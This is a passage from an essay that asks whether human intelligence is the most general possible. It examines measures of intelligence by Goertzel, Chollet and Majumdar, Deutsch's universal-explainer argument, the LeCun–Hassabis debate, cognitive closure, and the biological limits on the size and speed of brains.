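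The efficient version can also favour agents that do hardly anything. An agent that scored only 0.1 in both contexts but used 0.1 units of resources would get an efficient score of 1, far above either of the others. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low resource use as one goal among several and looking for Pareto-optimal agents. This avoids the problem, but many agents will then be Pareto-optimal, and the method won't rank them.

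Changing the weights reverses which agent is broader. With the first set, foraging contributes 0.72 of agent 1's total of 0.76, or about 95%, so its breadth is only 0.30 bits. Agent 2's shares are about 77% and 23%, which gives 0.78 bits. Resources cancel out of these shares because each agent uses the same amount in both contexts. With the second set, agent 1's shares are about 53% and 47%, making it the broader of the two. Its abilities haven't changed, but its weakness at bargaining now offsets the extra weight on bargaining, so its total is more evenly spread.

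Breadth also doesn't measure how well an agent performs. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.01 on both tasks has the maximum breadth of 1 bit, slightly more than an agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8. Few people would call the first agent more general, so breadth is informative only alongside a measure of ability.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. It argues that we can't infer that an AI system has broad abilities from an excellent IQ score, or rule out outstanding general intelligence because the system makes an error on a seemingly obvious task. In the example, each agent's two original scores are more informative than any figure in the table.

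### Chollet's measure of learning

The measures described so far score an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it gained the ability. Chollet's 2019 measure instead scores how efficiently an agent learns. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

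Suppose two programs reach the same skill level at a card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. If they began with equally little relevant knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. But if its programmers had built in a good strategy, learning in 20 games would be very little evidence of intelligence. The tasks must also require some generalisation, because a program that meets only situations it has practised could succeed by memorising them.

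Roughly speaking, for each task in a chosen range, Chollet's formula divides the difficulty of the generalisation required by the sum of the learner's relevant prior knowledge and its experience. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the tasks and skill levels the user values more. Goertzel's efficient measure counts the resources an agent uses while performing a task, whereas Chollet's counts the prior knowledge and experience the agent needed to become good at it. A machine could therefore outperform people at every job and still rank below them on Chollet's measure if it needed far more experience to learn those jobs.

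The difficulty is that people are born with a great deal of prior knowledge, thanks to evolution, and nobody knows how to measure it. Chollet proposes testing people and machines on tasks that draw only on a few basic kinds of knowledge that humans acquire very early, such as ideas about objects, numbers and simple geometry. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow this plan. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means testing machines on the assumptions that come most naturally to people. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence can only be measured relative to a human range of tasks.

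The formula also has the same problem as universal intelligence. Chollet defines both prior knowledge and the difficulty of generalisation using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of machine.

### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system generally intelligent is meaningless without naming a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. He lists nine conditions that a system must meet to count as AGI relative to these choices, including breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and accurate confidence in its own success. To meet the breadth condition, an agent must reach a set score on a large enough proportion of tasks drawn at random, such as 0.7 on 95% of them. This is better than Goertzel's entropy in one respect, because an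 agent that is equally bad at everything fails.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can meet the conditions under one distribution of tasks and fail them under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that is good at one task and bad at another, and compares a world containing only the first task with a world containing only the second. The result is sound for breadth, but it follows almost immediately from the definition. A world with a single task probably couldn't test all nine conditions, since they include competence at combinations of tasks. The proof also uses two extreme distributions, so it doesn't show that an agent could pass under one plausible distribution and fail under another.

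Majumdar's conclusion that generality is undefined without a distribution is also too strong. We always need to say which tasks count, but not always how much weight each one gets. Majumdar himself proves that over a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. So if it does well on every task on the list, it does well however often each one comes up. Dominance doesn't need a distribution either. Majumdar rejects worst-case standards because a single task designed to defeat the agent would ruin its score. This is a serious objection if the list includes every conceivable task, but not if it is a sensible list of human jobs.

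In another theorem, on fragility, Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make an agent lose its status as an AGI. His proof moves some of the weight to a task that the agent fails, and the weight moved has to exceed the failure rate that the breadth condition allows. But an arbitrarily small shift is enough only when the agent is already at the allowed failure rate. If the condition allows 5% failures and the agent fails 2% of the time, no shift of less than three percentage points can disqualify it.

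The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar's robustness condition tolerates some failures, but he argues that an agent fails it if there is any chance that a disturbance will badly reduce the agent's performance. An agent that gets much worse on 1% of tasks still meets a requirement to avoid such a drop on 95% of them, so the last step of the proof works only if the tolerance is zero.

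Majumdar also sets a limit on the average gap between an agent's results on the tasks it trained on and its results on new ones. The gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training tasks and *I* measures how much information the agent absorbed from them. If *I* is 50 and *n* is 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small *I* therefore makes training results a more reliable guide to results on new tasks, although Majumdar infers the opposite, that good results are then weak evidence of broad transfer. The formula limits the error in measuring transfer, not the amount of transfer an agent can achieve.

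Majumdar claims that no program can reliably certify that agents are AGIs, even if the program is an agent examining itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a property that only some programs have. The theorem depends on the possibility that a program runs forever, but Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. If every agent must stop within a million steps and the list of tasks is finite, a checker can run each agent on every task, go through all its possible random choices and add up the scores. The checker would eventually finish, though it could take an extremely long time.

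Practical tests don't need that much certainty. If an agent fails 10% of tasks and the limit is 5%, testing it on a thousand random tasks will almost certainly show that it exceeds the limit. Doubt remains mainly about agents close to the limit, or about whether the sample represents the tasks that matter. Majumdar is right that a claim of generality should specify a range of tasks and a budget, but his theorems don't show that such claims are hopelessly fragile or impossible to check.

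### Where humans rank

Whichever universal machine we choose, an AIXI built for that machine scores at least as high as any human on universal intelligence. This doesn't settle Goertzel's claim that humans are not maximal, because AIXI is not physically possible and its lead over people depends on the choice of machine. If human behaviour is computable, Leike and Hutter's construction gives a machine on which humans score almost as high as AIXI.

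For agents with a limited lifespan, such as humans, Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result that every policy is the only optimal one on some universal machine. Any one person's way of behaving would therefore get the maximum score on a measure that uses the right machine. So humans do not necessarily fall short of the maximum on every measure of this kind.

This is not evidence that humans are near the top in a more interesting sense, because the same construction works for an agent that does nothing. It would also require a very contrived machine, since someone would have to build in a description of the favoured person's behaviour, possibly down to the setting of every synapse.

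Goertzel's own measures fit his claim better, because he was comparing humans with what is possible relative to the goals and environments they evolved for. We can choose weights that at least roughly reflect those goals and environments, and his 2010 paper describes a way to estimate the measures by observing real systems. If resources don't count, humans almost certainly don't achieve the maximum score. That would require taking the best available action in every weighted context, and people forget where they saw food and misread their rivals' intentions. An agent with the same abilities and a better memory would score higher.

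If resources do count, the answer is much less clear. AIXI is ruled out, because its reward divided by unlimited resources is zero. A better memory or a more careful judgement of a rival might use more resources than the extra reward justifies. The formula shows which quantities to compare, but their values depend on what brains and other physical machines can do with a given amount of energy, space and time.

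## The argument that humans have already reached the top

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation, argues that people can already understand anything that is understandable. If he is right, an alien or a machine might think faster or remember more than humans, but humans could still understand all of its thoughts. The range of things a mind can understand may be easier to settle than how much a physical machine could achieve with a brain's supply of energy, which we have to study brains and machines to find out.

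### Deutsch's premises

Deutsch set out the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in several essays. It has five premises:

1. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate anything a physical object does, as precisely as we like.
2. Thinking is a form of computation, and brains can perform a universal set of basic operations. They can therefore carry out any computation that another mind can.
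3. The remaining differences are in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.
4. People can create new explanations as well as run programs, and there is no higher form of this ability.
5. The world is explicable, so nothing in it is beyond people in principle.

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes Deutsch's conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". He counts any true AGI as a person.

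The first premise is that computation is universal. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch says this follows from the known laws of physics, so it is more than a metaphor for the mind. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) uses this premise to answer the fear that humans would be to AGIs as insects are to humans. He argues that any computer with a universal set of operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever AGIs can, limited only by speed and memory. He adds that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

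This sort of universality is easy to achieve, though. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* points out that a hacked Game Boy could also run any conceivable program, but it doesn't write poetry. Deutsch therefore needs the premise about explanations. He thinks people create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that apes don't do this at all, even when they learn useful behaviour from one another.

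Deutsch is less sure that this ability has only one level. In passages from his book collected in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he admits that intermediate levels of universality are conceivable. He tentatively assumes there are none, because the special attributes of human minds seem to have arrived in a single jump. If he is wrong, humans could be at an intermediate level themselves.

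Even if Deutsch is right, a universal explainer may achieve little. He says people had the full mental potential of modern humans for a very long time but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He also says one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. So his argument is about what minds could understand in principle, and it allows for enormous differences in what they achieve.

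### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about a similar claim. As The Decoder reports, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans' apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people are terrible at compared with computers because they can't explore the tree of possible moves quickly or hold enough of it in memory.

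Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". In his sense, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, may not play perfectly, he said, but he has finite memory and limited time for each move.

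LeCun, Goldfeder and two other colleagues replied in a 2026 position paper. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that humans have either. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but think this doesn't matter, because real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and LeCun's counting argument applies to them anyway. They also think Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

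The chess example is more persuasive than the counting argument, because people do care about playing chess well. But LeCun himself blames people's weakness at chess on limited speed and memory, and Hassabis and Deutsch accept that brains have both limits. Hassabis is mostly talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. Goertzel's claim is about real systems with limited resources, so LeCun's position is closer to it.

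Hassabis's claim is also false if taken literally and if "learning" means working out a pattern from data. A universal machine can *run* every program, but Legg's theorem about prediction shows that no program can work out every other program's rule from its output. This is only a minor problem for his claim, because machines have the same limit.

His inclusion of foundation models is more awkward. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). In May, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reported that he thought AGI was possible within five years. If foundation models were approximate Turing machines but nowhere near AGI, then being an approximate Turing machine isn't enough for general intelligence in the sense he cares about.

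*Human ≠ AGI* quotes LeCun's thought experiment about learning, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the signals from its million fibres in a fixed way. The signals still carry the same information, and a computer given the shuffling pattern could undo it. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual brain are partly local and suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive next to each other.

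If he is right, a brain can't learn every computable skill by practice, even with a lifetime of data. Deutsch could accept this, since the child might still grow up to understand exactly what the surgeon did, and perhaps design a device to reverse it.

### Following a program, finding one and understanding it

Alan Turing based his machines on a human clerk who follows written rules with a pencil and paper. The clerk can carry out any program, given enough paper. In principle, a clerk who has never heard of chess could follow the instructions of the best chess engine and beat Magnus Carlsen.

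But suppose the engine examines a million positions a second and spends a minute on each move. If the clerk needs ten seconds for each position, one move will take 19 years of work without sleep. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post criticising Deutsch, compares his argument to saying that all computers are equally capable because they are all universal.

A better method sometimes makes up for slow hardware. In the travelling salesman problem, someone has to find the shortest round trip through a group of cities. With 15 cities there are about 44 billion possible routes, and a clerk who spent a minute on each would need 83,000 years. The clerk could instead work out the best paths through small groups of cities and use those to find the best paths through larger groups. That takes about 750,000 additions, or about three months at ten seconds each. This supports Deutsch's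 emphasis on knowledge, because the better method saves the clerk far more time than any plausible increase in speed would.

Even with the improved method, the clerk would need about 100 billion years for 50 cities, while a computer that does a billion additions a second would need about ten years. Other methods are faster on most real maps, but nobody knows one that is fast on every possible map.

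LeCun says in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that early AI researchers ran into the same difficulty. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They thought it could solve any problem that could be stated as a search, as long as there was a way to check proposed solutions. They didn't realise that most such searches take far too long. So the fact that a system would eventually solve a problem doesn't show that it can solve it in practice.

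Because people don't live forever, their processing speed can limit what they are able to learn. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn a task. If it would take more than 120 years, which he considers a very optimistic lifespan, no human can learn it, even though a fast enough computer might do so in seconds.

Someone also has to find a program before anyone can follow it. A clerk can use the improved method for planning routes without having the talent to invent it. The universality of computation guarantees that a person could follow the instructions for any discovery, but not that they would ever have come up with those instructions.

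A person can also follow a program without understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines teaching the rules of Boolean logic to a child in kindergarten. The child could then perform any computational operation, including every step of a calculation in semiconductor physics, but wouldn't know what the steps were for and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

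A human who can emulate a mind may still not be able to think its thoughts, which is a serious problem for the argument that no intelligence can be more general than ours. Suppose a clerk spends a million years emulating an alien mathematician by hand, and at the end writes down the alien's new proof. If anyone understood the proof along the way, it was the alien, and the clerk may still find it incomprehensible.

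Deutsch can't dismiss the difference between running a program and understanding it, because he says that computer programs to date have no idea what they are doing or why, and that getting better at pretending to think is not the same as getting closer to thinking. So he can't show that humans can understand everything just by showing that they can compute everything. He has to rely on the more tentative premise that the human ability to create explanations has no higher form.

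### The same mind, a thousand times faster

Deutsch's exception for speed and memory is a large one. Suppose someone could run an exact copy of a person's mind at 1,000 times normal speed. In a day, the copy would do nearly three years of thinking. By Deutsch's standard the two would still be equals, because the copy would have no ideas that the original couldn't have had eventually.

The copy and the original would look unequal in almost any contest. If both had to prepare a court case by tomorrow, the copy could read every relevant judgment, write several drafts and rehearse its answers to each objection, while the original would barely have time to read the file. In a negotiation, the copy could spend more than a quarter of an hour thinking about each second of conversation. It could learn a language over a weekend if it had suitable recordings and didn't have to wait for someone to talk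 to.

Some tasks would benefit much less. The copy couldn't make bread rise faster or get the results of a drug trial sooner, although it might plan a better trial. In the 50-city problem, a thousandfold increase in speed would let it handle only about nine more cities with the same method in the same time. But the copy would never do worse than the original, provided it could slow down when that helped. It would therefore dominate the original, in the sense used earlier, as long as we ignored the resources needed to run it. If each thought took the same energy as before, the copy would need 1,000 times the power.

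The faster copy is no evidence against the claim that human intelligence is maximal if "maximal" refers to range. But if it refers to performance, human intelligence is not maximal as long as anyone could build such a copy, even though the copy thinks in exactly the same way. How much faster than neurons a thinking machine could run depends on physics, not on universality.

Deutsch replies that machines with better hardware wouldn't surpass people, because the same technology would speed up human thought. He expects humans to achieve digital immortality, perhaps before anyone builds an AGI. He may be right, but he is comparing machines with enhanced future humans, while Goertzel's claim is about the abilities humans have now.

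The kind of enhancement matters too. A pencil extends people's memory and a computer calculates quickly for them, but neither makes them think a thousand times faster. A person who had to approve each of a fast machine's decisions would slow it down. Yampolskiy expects a human who merges with a much more advanced AI to become a "useless bottleneck". To keep up, people would need to change their brains or run their minds on other hardware, and it is debatable whether they would then still count as human.

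### Which kinds of superintelligence Deutsch's argument allows

*Human ≠ AGI* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence, such as the copy above, is like a human who thinks much faster. A collective superintelligence is like a very capable group of humans. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans can't.

Deutsch's argument allows the first of these, and collective superintelligence too. He points out that an AGI program could run on many computers at once. A thousand copies of a good engineer could check a thousand parts of an aircraft in the time one engineer takes to check one. They would be less useful for a long argument in which each step depends on the one before, where a single fast mind has the advantage. Either way, no copy would need to have a thought that the original couldn't have.

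A large company already outperforms any one person at designing aircraft, so a collective doesn't have to be artificial to exceed an individual human. If "humans" means the whole of humanity, a collective superintelligence would have to outperform several billion people and all their institutions. Their main weakness is that they communicate slowly and often work against each other.

Deutsch's argument excludes only an extreme version of quality superintelligence, though he seems to rule out this form entirely. Suppose two minds have the same speed and memory, but one usually sees the rule behind a set of observations after three examples and the other needs 300. Even if both could eventually understand every rule, the first would be better at science, and no theorem about universal computers prevents such a difference.

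According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch attributes differences between people to the knowledge and explanations they have acquired, and denies that they differ in intelligence itself. On that view, a slower learner lacks some good ideas about how to learn, but could acquire them. This may be true of some differences. Even if it were true of all of them, a machine that started with much better ideas about how to learn could outperform people until they caught up, and it might be improving in the meantime.

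So Deutsch's conclusion is compatible with machines that think faster than people, work together in huge numbers and need far less evidence to reach the right answer. But it rules out a machine with ideas that no human could ever understand, however long the machine spent explaining them and whatever tools the human used.

### Whether some truths are closed to human minds

Some philosophers think there are ideas that humans can't understand. Noam Chomsky, the linguist, distinguishes problems, which humans can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be beyond them because of the way their minds work. A rat can learn many mazes, but it can't learn one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, since it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky sees humans as another kind of animal, so he expects them to have limits of their own.

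Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure. He calls a mind closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to understand things that are closed to a rat, and a person things that are closed to a monkey. McGinn argued in 1989 that humans are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, because we observe our experiences only by introspection and our neurons only by studying the brain, and neither method reveals the link. He thinks the link is natural and that another kind of mind might find it unremarkable.

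The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar suggestion, comparing humans to chimpanzees that can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencils and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no automation could provide, Deutsch argues, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world isn't explicable. Deutsch considers this no better than an appeal to the supernatural, because we could invent any realm we liked and say that only superhumans can explain it.

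The second half of this reply doesn't work, because something can be explicable to one mind but not to another. Quantum theory isn't supernatural, even though no chimpanzee will ever understand it. Deutsch would answer that the comparison fails because people create explanations and chimpanzees don't. But this assumes that anyone who can create explanations can eventually create all of them, which Chomsky and McGinn deny.

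Deutsch is more convincing when he objects that claims that some questions are closed to humans are arbitrary, because it is very hard to tell a closed question from one that people haven't answered yet. Humans took thousands of years to explain why children resemble their parents, and for most of that time they lacked the necessary concepts. They developed those concepts by experimenting and building on each other's work, which rats can't do to anything like the same extent. So the fact that humans haven't yet explained consciousness is weak evidence that they never will. But the fact that people understand everything they have managed to understand so far is no evidence that their understanding has no limits.

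Some truths may also be beyond human understanding only because they are too complicated. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun describes living cells as too complex for a single human to understand. He hopes that AI systems will predict how cells behave without anyone first reducing that behaviour to equations. A person might follow any small part of such a model without ever grasping why the whole cell behaves as it does. Perhaps someone will find a simpler description, as astronomers did when they realised that the planets orbit the Sun. But even if everything in the world can be explained, some explanations may be too long for a human to hold in mind.

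alanf, who defends Deutsch on the website LessWrong, puts the burden of proof on the other side. If people learn to write AGIs, he argues, speed and memory will no longer limit human understanding, so anyone who believes in a limit has to say where else it would come from. Chomsky's answer would be that it comes from the structure of the mind. Just as the wiring of the visual brain suits unscrambled images, people's ways of forming concepts may suit some subjects and not others. Whether tools and new hardware could overcome such a limit depends on what they changed. A notebook leaves the mind's structure alone, but a new part of the brain might not.

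Even if some truths are closed to humans, there may be no more general mind, because those truths could be closed to every physically possible mind. To show that humans aren't the most general intelligence possible, we would need a truth that another mind could understand and no human could. People would find such a truth hard to recognise. They could check the other mind's predictions and use its inventions, but they might be unable to tell whether it had an explanation they could never understand or one they hadn't yet learned.

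The commenter with the kindergarten example accepts that a person whose brain slowly merged with better hardware might come to understand anything. But that person might not be able to explain it to their earlier self. If so, Deutsch could be right about what people can become while Goertzel is right about what they are now.

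## Biological evidence on whether the human brain is a maximum

Whatever people could understand with unlimited time and better tools, their brains run on about 20 watts and once had to fit through a birth canal. Goertzel makes the bolder claim that the human brain probably isn't the best possible even for the life it evolved for. Biologists can't compare it with every alternative, but they can study why brains didn't evolve to be larger and whether natural selection could have missed a better design.

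### The timing argument

Nick Bostrom thinks humans are far from the most intelligent biological species possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he calls them "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He says humans filled that niche because they got there first, and doubts that they are well adapted to it.

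The argument depends on culture changing much faster than genes. Suppose intelligence rises slowly in some lineage, and a species needs a certain minimum to invent farming, writing and science. The first species to reach that minimum will build a civilisation before evolution can make it much cleverer, so it will usually be only just intelligent enough to build one.

But humans took a long time to begin farming. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* dates *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and the first behaviourally modern humans to about 77,000 years ago. Brains were already about their modern size near the earlier date, although their shape kept changing. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, more than 11,000 generations later at 25 years per generation. Some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults in fewer than 400 generations, so natural selection had time to raise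 intelligence further if that would have helped people have more surviving descendants.

The ability to start a civilisation may have come late, through changes in the brain that skulls don't show, in which case the timing argument still holds. Or people may have had the ability early but lacked accumulated knowledge, large populations or a stable climate. Deutsch's explanation, that early cultures suppressed new ideas, is of this second kind. If it is right, humans were above the minimum needed to start a civilisation for most of their history, and they may be well above it now.

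If human brains stopped growing for thousands of generations, that wouldn't show they were near the maximum. The most likely reason is that a bigger brain's disadvantages would have outweighed its benefits for a forager. The size at which the two balance depends on the forager's way of life, and it could be far below what is physically possible.

A weaker version of Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on timing. Suppose lineages stop at different levels of intelligence, and each level is half as common as the one below. Then half of all species capable of civilisation have the lowest sufficient level, and seven-eighths have one of the lowest three. The exact ratio is invented, but the founders of a civilisation would probably be near the minimum level needed whenever high levels are much rarer than low ones. This seems to be true of animals on Earth.

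Neither version tests Goertzel's bolder claim, because the niche Bostrom has in mind is starting a technological civilisation. Humans could be barely good enough for that and still be unbeatable at finding food and dealing with rivals.

### What limits a brain

Brains use a lot of energy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report that the human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. The brain's twenty watts comes to roughly 410 kilocalories a day, which a forager has to find even in a bad season. Bats that hunt in uncluttered places, where flying takes a lot of energy but little thought, have relatively small brains. However, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* cites evidence that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, perhaps because they cope better with unfamiliar problems.

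Birth sets another limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through a pelvis that also suits walking upright. Brains could do more of their growing after birth, but a longer infancy was very risky for most of human history.

Wiring becomes harder as a brain grows. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses, so each neuron has about 1,200 to 12,000 connections on average. If the number of neurons doubled and each one stayed connected to the same proportion of the others, the brain would need four times as many connections, and many would have to be longer.

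Longer connections also cause delays. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms have similar frequencies. Larger brains may maintain these frequencies by using a small number of thick, fast nerve fibres for long distances. Jiang relays the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles determine the frequencies, because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands have to reach the muscles within similar times.

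Computers have limits too, but they are very different ones.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as the owner can supply and cool |
| Size | Limited by birth and by the body's energy supply | Can fill a building |
| Speed of signals | 0.1 to 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Rate of basic operations | Up to about 200 a second per neuron | Billions a second per processor core |
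| Storage | About 50 terabytes at most | Owners can add more |

The nerve speeds come from *The goo that binds us*, the figure of 200 operations a second from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), and the storage estimate from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). In the time the fastest nerve signal takes to travel 15 centimetres, light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres. A machine could therefore be spread across a large region, and its parts could still communicate at least as quickly as opposite sides of a brain.

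Brains compare much better with computer chips when energy use is taken into account. *Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ on 700 watts. By these figures, the brain does about 3,500 times as much per watt. If the brain's rate is only 10¹⁵, its advantage falls to about 35 times. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many chip operations would replace one event at a synapse.

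The brain clearly hasn't reached the limit of what physics permits on its energy budget. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a 20-watt device at body temperature could rewrite at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, given the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for each bit. If each of the brain's operations rewrites ten bits, that is about 6,700 times Bostrom's upper estimate. Nobody knows how to build anything close to this limit, and a real machine would also need energy to move signals and correct errors.

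### Ten bits a second

People also seem to get surprisingly little out of their brains. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, equivalent to choosing among about 1,000 equally likely actions each second. For example, an expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it easy to guess. The typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

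Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate at which people process information. In 2023, Tommy Cherry looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the hands and voice can't be a tight bottleneck, because perception and movement run at matching rates.

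Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, vastly more than the whole person does, and that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much as the whole person. They don't think a shortage of neurons explains why the whole person transmits so little. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions that monkeys make in experiments, and a fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

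Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people thinking about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. They suggest that nervous systems first evolved to steer animals towards food. An animal can only be in one place and go one way at a time, and thought may have kept the same limit.

Critics question what the figure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. The calculation uses 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second. This overstates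 the information in posture, because joints move together and a knee's position now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later.

Jiang thinks the 10 bits a second measure only high-level choices. Someone solving a cube decides which face to turn, while practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. Estimates for speech also depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough typical value.

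A low rate of information also doesn't mean low intelligence, because the rate measures how fast people make choices, not how good the choices are. A chess player with 35 legal moves conveys about five bits by choosing one, whether the move is good or bad.

People's inability to think several thoughts at once is more relevant to Goertzel's claim. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Even in a small band of foragers, following several conversations at once would surely have been useful. But serial thought may also have benefits, such as stopping a body from acting on two plans at once. Zheng and Meister also point out that our ancestors lived in a world slow enough for 10 bits a second to suffice.

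### Trade-offs that could hold humans at a local optimum

A design is at a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design might be better. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011) that human minds are often at a local optimum. Stimulants can improve attention in people who find it hard to concentrate, but people who already concentrate well may do worse on them. A driver who attended perfectly to one car would miss the others. A person who remembered every detail of every meal might struggle to notice what the poisonous ones had in common.

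If Hills and Hertwig are right, imagining a human with one ability improved isn't enough to show that humans fall short of the maximum. A better memory might make some tasks harder, and then the altered person wouldn't dominate the original. But the evidence doesn't show that every improvement has such a drawback. Some people learn faster than others, and nobody has found a matching disadvantage in every faster learner.

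A brain larger than ours may also be able to process more information. *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), by the neuroscientist Michel Hofman, argues that as a brain grows, its wiring and signal delays eventually cancel the benefit of having more neurons. It estimates that processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a modern human brain. That leaves considerable room for growth, although people sometimes cite limits of this kind as a reason to think humans are near the top. If energy use rose in proportion to size, a brain 2.6 times as large would need about 660 more kilocalories a day, which would have been a heavy burden for a forager but is trivial for someone with easy access to food.

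A larger brain alone wouldn't guarantee much more intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so differences in size statistically account for only about 11% of the variation in ability.

### When evolution leaves room for improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg propose that anyone who claims a change would improve the human body or mind should explain why we haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they think there are three kinds of good answer.

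*Conditions may have changed.* More brain growth before birth would once have endangered mothers and used up scarce food, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. The test is useful because not every proposed enhancement passes it. A drug that reduces the need for sleep would probably be safe if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand.

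*Our aims may differ from what natural selection favours.* Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. A talent for mathematics could be valuable to the person who has it, and to everyone else, without leading to more descendants.

*Evolution may have been unable to make the change.* Bostrom and Sandberg point out that people have tools and materials that evolution lacked. They advise caution, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't.

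Only the last answer supports Goertzel's bolder claim. The other two are compatible with a brain that was ideal for helping foragers survive and have children. They show that humans could be better at living in cities or doing physics, which supports only the weaker claim that humans aren't maximal in general.

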